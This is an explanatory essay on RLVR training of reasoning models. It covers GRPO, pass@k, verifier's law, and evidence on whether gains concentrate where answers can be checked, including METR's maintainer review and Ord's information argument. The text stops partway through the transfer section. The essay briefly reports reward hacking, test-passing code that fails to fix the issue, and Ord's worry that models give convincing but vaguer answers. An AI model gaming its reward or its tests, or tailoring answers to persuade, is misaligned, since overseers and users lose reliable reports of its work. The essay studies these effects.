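# Did training on checkable answers improve reasoning models mainly where answers can be checked?

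## What does training on checkable answers reward, and how are its gains measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers make these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where a program can do the marking. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting gains are mainly in the subjects where the marking took place or carry over to law, conversation and prose. They also disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or makes it more dependable at what it could already do. Much of the disagreement depends on what the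 reward contains and which number researchers use to measure improvement.

### Base models, imitation and reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Studies of reinforcement learning use "base model" for whatever model the reinforcement learning started from, even if that model had already been trained further. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from raw text predictors for mathematics. For code, they start from models that had already learned to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model, because reinforcement learning on a raw model tends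 to be unstable there. A gain "over the base model" can therefore mean different things in different papers, or within one paper.

Imitation is the main alternative to trial and error. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on a curated set of prompts paired with the responses they want. In distillation, a stronger model writes those responses, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them, including the reasoning steps. DeepSeek released several small models that it made this way from R1. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts and receives only a score, with no target text to imitate, so what it learns depends on where the score comes from.

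For chat assistants, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer. That network then scores every attempt during training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model scores the whole response without being given a correct answer, so it can be used for essays as well as arithmetic. But as training goes on, the model being trained can find outputs that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not using reward models on R1's reasoning tasks.

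Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a check where the reward model was. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, which keeps the objective of RLHF and swaps in a function that tests whether the answer is correct. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, the training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,], \qquad r(x,y) \in \{0,1\}.$$

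Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Because $r$ is always 0 or 1, its average $J$ is the probability that one attempt at a training problem succeeds.

Real systems add a little to this reward. *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point (the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. None of these additions depends on the quality of the reasoning. A wrong derivation that happens to end in 12 gets the same reward as a sound one, and a clear explanation gets no more than a muddled one.

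### How o1 and R1 made the method standard

*Tulu 3*, from November 2024, reported modest gains. The training set contained about 30,000 grade-school word problems, competition mathematics problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the word problems, from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on the constraints. Its average score across all the paper's benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

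The method became prominent through larger projects. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model whose chain of thought the company had trained with what it called large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with an average of 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the reward. That month CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had released little explicit information about how the training worked. The claim that o1 is a product of RLVR is therefore an inference, though a widely shared one. The same caution applies to most leading models released since.

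DeepSeek published its training recipe in January 2025. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only rule-based rewards, with no supervised fine-tuning. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew much longer during training and began to include re-checking and changes of approach, which nobody had written into the training data for that stage. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1-Zero was limited at writing and open-domain question answering because this training concentrated on reasoning tasks. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised data and a final stage with reward models. Because the recipe was public, many groups could then run the experiment on small models. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for post-training large reasoning models.

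### One update, with numbers

The objective doesn't specify how to change the model's parameters. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a version of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. Both algorithms compare the reward for each result with an expected reward. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, while GRPO estimates it from the model's other attempts at the same question.

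An update for one problem goes as follows. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts. The verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is correct, gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. It limits how much the training objective can improve from a large change to a token's probability in one step.

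If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two large positive values balance the six small negative ones. Other splits give the following values.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
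|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the group to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when all attempts get the same result.

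Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, eight attempts all fail about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. A popular variant called DAPO discards these groups and draws replacements. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with DAPO, includes in its objective the condition that every group has at least one right and one wrong attempt. Discarding unanimous groups saves computation, but RLVR in this form can still only work on problems that the model sometimes solves, and much of the later dispute about new abilities starts from this fact.

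Every token of an attempt also receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces everything in a correct solution, including any false starts or lucky recoveries. The reinforcement of useless parts should cancel out because they also appear in failed attempts, but this takes many attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts.

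GRPO and RLVR are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, while *Tulu 3* used PPO with a verifier. R1-Zero combined GRPO with a rule-based check, and that combination became common.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Most published scores for reasoning models are pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over a benchmark's problems. Evaluators usually sample several attempts per problem and average the results, because one attempt at each of a few dozen exam questions gives a very noisy score. RLVR also maximises pass@1, but benchmarks measure it on problems outside the training set.

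The other measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. One could estimate it by drawing $k$ attempts and looking for a success, but the estimate would jump about from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, draw a larger number $n$ of attempts, count the $c$ that are correct, and compute for each problem

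$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and $k = 3$, 56 of the 120 possible picks contain only failures, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is right on average for any $n$ of at least $k$. They also show that calculating pass@3 directly from the observed success rate of 20%, which gives $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$, produces estimates that are too low on average.

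The two measures can differ widely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem in the paper, Codex had a 0.5% chance of passing in a single attempt. A one-attempt test would almost always record a failure on that problem, but a hundred attempts have about a 39% chance of including a success.

Unlike pass@1, pass@k depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, and another always solves two of them and never the other eight. Both have a pass@1 of 0.20, but with ten attempts per problem the first reaches about 0.89 while the second stays at 0.20. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large $k$ to measure coverage, the set of problems a model can solve at all. A base model may overtake its own trained version at large $k$, and the value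 of $k$ beyond which it leads is called the crossover.

Pass@k can mislead when read this way. It depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Guessing is a more serious problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the metric with a model that passes 50 times in 200, for a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options produces the same two figures. Guessing hardly ever gets a program through a full set of tests, so Yue and colleagues treat pass@k as dependable for code. For mathematics, they read a sample of the solutions by hand to check whether the reasoning was sound.

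A high pass@k helps a user only if someone can pick out the correct attempt from the failures. Majority voting doesn't require this, because the model answers many times and its most common answer becomes the final one. On the 2024 AIME, voting raised o1's score from 74% to 83% with 64 attempts, and R1-Zero's from 77.9% to 86.7%. These voting scores often appear beside pass@1 in announcements and are easy to confuse with pass@k.

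### Checkability is a matter of degree

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a verifier, but not a perfect one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, the reward only has to be reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task. Tasks vary widely in how well they meet that standard.

Formal proofs can be checked most completely. A program checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so it verifies the reasoning as well as the result. An error can still enter when somebody translates the original question into the formal language. DeepSeek left proofs in ordinary prose out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine. So even in mathematics, R1's training covered only problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

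For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Tests work better than comparing the code with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that a standard measure of textual similarity gave overlapping scores to correct and incorrect programs. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and HumanEval has only 7.7 tests per problem on average. To build good tests for competition problems, DeepSeek had a model generate candidates, discarded those that correct submissions failed, and kept those that exposed incorrect submissions.

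A numerical answer is simpler to check and easier to get right without sound reasoning. The program takes the final answer from an agreed place and compares it with the reference answer, the known solution stored with the question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this simple but brittle, because a model may solve the problem but write the result in a form that the rule doesn't match, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Modern systems add symbolic simplification to catch such cases. Multiple-choice questions avoid this formatting problem but allow more lucky guesses. All 22,000 of R1's science training questions were multiple-choice.

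Free-form answers that have a reference, such as a sentence naming the cause of an effect, are harder to check because two correct sentences may share hardly a word. For these, developers use a model-based verifier, a language model that judges whether the answer and the reference agree. Its verdict is a prediction and can be wrong. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, classes its general visual questions as verifiable tasks, although another language model grades the answers. So "verifiable" in a paper's title doesn't always mean that a fixed rule checked the answers.

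Open-ended tasks have no reference answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives ethical deliberation as an example, and essays, advice and research plans are others. For these tasks, developers instead use reward models or rubric rewards, where a judge model marks the response against a written list of criteria. Some tasks are partly checkable. The constraints in *Tulu 3* are features of a response that a program can test, so if a prompt asks for an essay of at least 400 words, the program can check only the essay's length.

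Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward* that RLVR and RLHF normally differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so simply comparing two finished models cannot show whether the prompts or the reward made the difference.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei bases a prediction on this scale. He starts with the difference in effort between solving a task and checking the answer. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could propose in one line would take years to test.

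People can change the gap by doing some of the checking work in advance. With an answer key, even a child can check whether 204 is the right answer to a competition problem, which nobody could tell at a glance without one. RLVR depends on collections of such prepared work, which exam boards and programming sites had built for human use long before RLVR existed.

Wei's law holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five conditions:

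1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks real quality closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond right and wrong.

The speed and scale conditions matter because R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts, and a person who spent one minute checking each would need more than 40 working years. Slow checking was a problem for DeepSeek even within programming. Checking a change to a large piece of software takes so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and it reported no great improvement over DeepSeek-V3 there. RLVR also fails the fifth condition, a graded score, because its reward is 0 or 1. Wei responds that averaging over many examples yields a graded score.

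Wei expects the law to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI systems much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others. He calls the two quantities in the law "proportional" but offers no scale for either, so the law is better read as a rule of thumb about where training effort is worthwhile. It also concerns only the tasks a model is trained on, and gives no reason to expect that practice at competition mathematics will or won't improve the model's legal analysis. If such practice carried over widely, the gap between verifiable and other tasks would be much smaller than Wei expects.

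His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular, which weakens his evidence somewhat. If researchers mostly build tests for what they can mark, we would see rapid progress on tests whether or not progress elsewhere was slower. To show that the gains are concentrated in checkable tasks, we would also need to measure progress on other tasks.

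## Have leading models improved more where answers can be checked?

The companies behind the leading reasoning models publish many benchmark scores but say little about how they trained the models, so the evidence on deployed systems is indirect. Researchers can compare how much different scores have risen, but they usually can't tell whether reinforcement learning, a better base model or something else raised them. The comparisons still help show where progress has been fast, and the earliest ones date from the launch of o1.

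### o1 against GPT-4o

In September 2024 OpenAI compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with GPT-4o on difficult open-ended prompts from many fields. Human trainers read an anonymous response from each model and voted for the one they preferred. o1-preview won by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but the trainers did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. One of these was "personal writing", where they preferred GPT-4o, according to the news item *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

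The gain looks concentrated in checkable subjects, but votes depend on how visible an improvement is as well as on its size. Voters can often see that one program works and another doesn't, but they may find it hard to tell two competent letters apart. OpenAI also doesn't say how much training on human preferences each model received. If o1-preview received less, that could explain why it lost on personal writing, regardless of the effect of its reasoning training.

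The table below uses OpenAI's exam scores for a finer comparison. It gives single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, MATH (competition problems), the three subjects of GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and MMLU (a broad exam with 57 subject categories). The last column is the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed, calculated as o1's gain over GPT-4o divided by the gap between GPT-4o's score and 100.

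| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 | 87% |
| GPQA physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 | 82% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 41% |
| GPQA biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 20% |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 23% |

(OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text of its announcement and 9.3% in the appendix, which the table follows.)

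Having checkable answers is evidently not enough for a large gain. All of these tests have answer keys, but o1 gained more than four times as many points in physics as in biology. The biology figure is noisy because that part has only 19 questions, but o1 also gained less in chemistry than in physics.

The tests also rank differently in the last two columns. o1 gained almost twice as many points on the AIME as on MATH, but removed a smaller share of the errors. It gained the fewest points on MMLU, where GPT-4o had already scored 88 and left little room to improve, but removed a slightly larger share of the errors there than in biology. Neither column is the correct measure, so there is no agreed way to say which of two exams a model improved on more, even when both have answer keys. Comparing an exam with an essay is harder still, since nobody knows what a perfect score on the essay would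 be.

### Where written reasoning helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, suggests why gains might differ between physics and biology. The study examined when models benefit from writing out their reasoning before answering. It tested prompts on ordinary chat models of the time, so the results aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They do concern the chain of thought, which reinforcement learning later trained.

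*To CoT or not to CoT?* searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons between them. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

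Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and giving the plan to a conventional solver program worked even better.

Most of the tasks that gained nothing were multiple-choice or short-answer questions about common sense, language or a passage of text. A program can mark those as easily as arithmetic. Gains in this study therefore depended more on whether a task involved calculation than on whether its answer could be checked. On BiGGen Bench, where models write free-form responses and another model grades them, planning the response first improved results only mildly.

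If the same pattern holds for reasoning models, their gains would cluster in mathematics and code even if developers had rewarded every subject equally. An argument by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, supports this possibility. He holds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises his argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) but objects that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning. Training may also make written reasoning useful on tasks where prompting for it did not help. Sprague and colleagues called for work on models trained more heavily to reason in this way.

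### Tests against reviewers in software

Since o1, scores on checkable benchmarks have risen very fast. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also asks each of its new Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing the program's correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

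Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress clearly accelerated on several measures, and that this seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks where correctness is harder to verify, and wants to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

Software allows a more direct comparison, because a test suite and a person can both mark the same code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has made this comparison twice. The first, *Research Update* (2025), used one attempt per task and assessed whether the code could be merged into the project without substantial extra work. The forum version, *METR Research Update*, covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't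 usable as written, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality.

In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. For the main results, they saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that had failed as rejections.

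Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had once accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance scores were still about 24 points below their test scores on average, compared with about 35 points before it.

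Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Tests written for one particular change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. METR looked for this in 31 changes, across 27 issues, that had failed the tests. It found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one issue.

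So test scores overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use, but METR's evidence that they also overstated improvement is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the adjusted acceptance rate is estimated to have risen faster than the test score.

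Even if the acceptance rate rose by fewer points than the test score, that wouldn't prove much. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If the test score rises from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. The test score has gained twice as many points, but both have grown by half, and the quality of a typical passing change is the same as before.

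The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from METR's data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fits several curves to the acceptance rates and finds that a flat line predicts them better than a gentle upward slope, with a Brier score (a measure of prediction error) of 0.0100 against 0.0129. Five models are too few to support such a strong claim, and METR's breakdown of the rejections contradicts it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, even though many changes that would once have failed the tests now had only code-quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

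METR is also cautious about the cause of the gap. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. One would expect this gap from models trained to pass tests, but also from a competent newcomer who has never seen the project's conventions.

### Research with and without a score

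Research is harder to check than code, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, introduces shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the answer can't be in the agent's training data. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question.

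Anthropic reports a much better result. In April 2026 it gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. Success was measured as the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 75% would close three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

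Both projects left the method open, but Anthropic's agents had a score, so they could check whether an idea worked and keep it if it did. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge their own progress. This is probably an important reason the outcomes differ, though the problems were different too and the shadow evaluations cover only two papers. The graders also knew which answer they had reached themselves, and may have been hard on other approaches. Anthropic says that people chose its problem and designed the scoring, and that the winning result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

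### Anthropic's single curve

Anthropic's essay argues more broadly that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including code quality and success on open-ended tasks. If that's right, models may simply have improved on checkable tasks first, and their judgement will improve later.

The main evidence is Claude's success rate in programming sessions by Anthropic's own staff. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure at the start what the answer will look like, it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In the essay's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours. Although nobody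 could have written down the answer in advance, it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped. Many tasks in this category may have similarly checkable results, which makes the increase weaker evidence about essays or strategy than it first appears.

A second measurement comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

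As the essay notes, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly. The rise between the two models is more useful. With 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of a little over 4 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, but the true rise could easily be half or one and a half times that size. The judge is a Claude model, so it may rate steps higher when they resemble its own, and newer models may have become more similar to it without becoming wiser.

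Human judges have biases too. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord says that models produce the answers their users will find convincing. He suggests that as models get better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify rather than more accurate. On a task with no answer key, a judge's scores could then rise without the work getting better.

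Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can close them. It is optimistic partly because models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then learned to do both. These are examples of progress on tasks without an obvious automatic check, but they don't show that models have improved as fast on such tasks as in mathematics.

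### Ord's case for uneven progress

Ord takes nearly the opposite view. In the interview, recorded in July 2026, he says the recent leaps are concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards, and that most work can't be checked this way. He says an AI system learning to run a profitable café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He adds that there is little theory of how a model could get past human level in such skills.

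Ord had set out the underlying argument the previous year, in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It compares how much information a model can receive from each token it processes under different kinds of training. In ordinary training on text, picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can already predict most of the text, so Ord estimates that about 3 of those bits are new to it.

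In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the expected information in the verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is one half. It is about 0.29 bits at a success rate of 5% and about 0.08 bits at 99%. The model therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token from an attempt that runs to 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token from a software task that needs a million tokens.

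Ord reconciles this with the success of reinforcement learning by distinguishing depth from breadth. A little information, all of it about one task, can make a model extremely good at that task. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at Go and at Atari video games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Earlier language models learned from text, which covers everything people write about, so they kept picking up abilities their developers hadn't planned. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Learning from human text also gets harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer experts to copy, so progress on skills without a usable reward might slow at about that level while checkable skills go past it.

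He acknowledges several weaknesses in the calculation. It gives a ceiling on what a model could learn from either kind of training, and a model may learn much less. Partial credit would carry more than one bit. Some information is also far more useful than other information, and much of the text on the internet is of very little use.

That last point weakens Ord's argument more than he allows. Training needs few bits to select a habit such as R1-Zero's re-checking if the base model already does it occasionally, and the habit could be useful in almost any subject. Counting bits shows how little a model can learn from the reward, but not how widely it can apply what it learns. Ord calls his conclusion a hypothesis, which seems right. His argument also distinguishes trained tasks from untrained ones, and checkability matters to it only because developers have mostly trained on what they could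 check.

### Computer use and the cost of practice

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding and mathematics. It's easy to check whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted, so if he is right, checkable tasks don't always improve quickly. He gives no scores, so this is an informed user's impression rather than a measurement.

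Patel's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can practise it at once in an environment that resets exactly. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a code project and set an agent to work on each, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its website's checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and applications, but this currently takes a lot of manual work. Other causes Patel mentions are that models are given less high-quality visual material in early training and that video fills up their working memory faster than text.

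Patel's argument refines Wei's verifier's law, which already requires checks that are fast and can run in bulk. Patel adds that a task can be hard to train on even when the check is instant, because the attempt itself may be slow or impossible to repeat. His examples are building a business, winning court cases and winning elections. Their outcomes are clear but take months or years to arrive, and nobody can replay an election a thousand times to see which speech made the difference.

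Based on this explanation, Patel expects computer use to improve a great deal once models can code well enough to build faithful copies of websites cheaply, while elections and court cases should stay difficult. If computer use still improved slowly with cheap simulators, one of his other explanations would look more plausible.

### What the developers trained on

All of these comparisons share a weakness, because we can't say that a skill improved without training unless we know that the developer didn't train it. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several leading developers, now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of that work goes into imitation websites and similar environments. Scale's Chetan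 Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens, but "there are fundamental limitations", and that developers' models are diverging as some concentrate on coding and others on business customers. Scale has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells environments and would sell fewer if one kind of training improved everything. But if Rane is right about the divergence, a strong result in accounting may mean only that the developer bought accounting tasks for training.

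A developer may also have trained open-ended skills directly, with a reward model or a judge. Improvement in those skills would then wrongly look like spillover from training on mathematics. Conversely, a company that put nine-tenths of its effort into code would see code improve most, even if reinforcement learning worked equally well everywhere.

Existing estimates of the spillover are guesses. One sceptic guesses that unverified tasks get less than 10% of the proportional improvement that verified tasks get. A more optimistic guess is that training on a related checkable task takes three to ten times as many samples to do as much good as training on the target task itself. The two guesses are about different quantities. If every tenfold increase in training adds the same amount to performance, the optimist's guess implies that the unverified task would trail by a fixed distance but improve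 just as fast. Under the sceptic's guess, it would improve at less than a tenth of the speed and fall further behind every year.

Telling these apart would require testing two copies of one model on other tasks, where the copies are identical except that only one was trained on checkable problems. No developer has released such a pair for a frontier system. The experiment takes little compute with small open-weight models, and many groups have run it.

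## Do gains from mathematics and code carry to other subjects with known answers?

Researchers have studied this by training small open-weight models on one subject and testing them on others. Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In one, most of the gains were in the subject used for training, and scores in other subjects fell. In the other, a model trained only on mathematics also improved at science, programming and several tests that need little reasoning. No model in either study has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about frontier systems.

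### Eighteen models and their base models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models that had publicly disclosed reinforcement-learning data with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on benchmarks in subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the rest.

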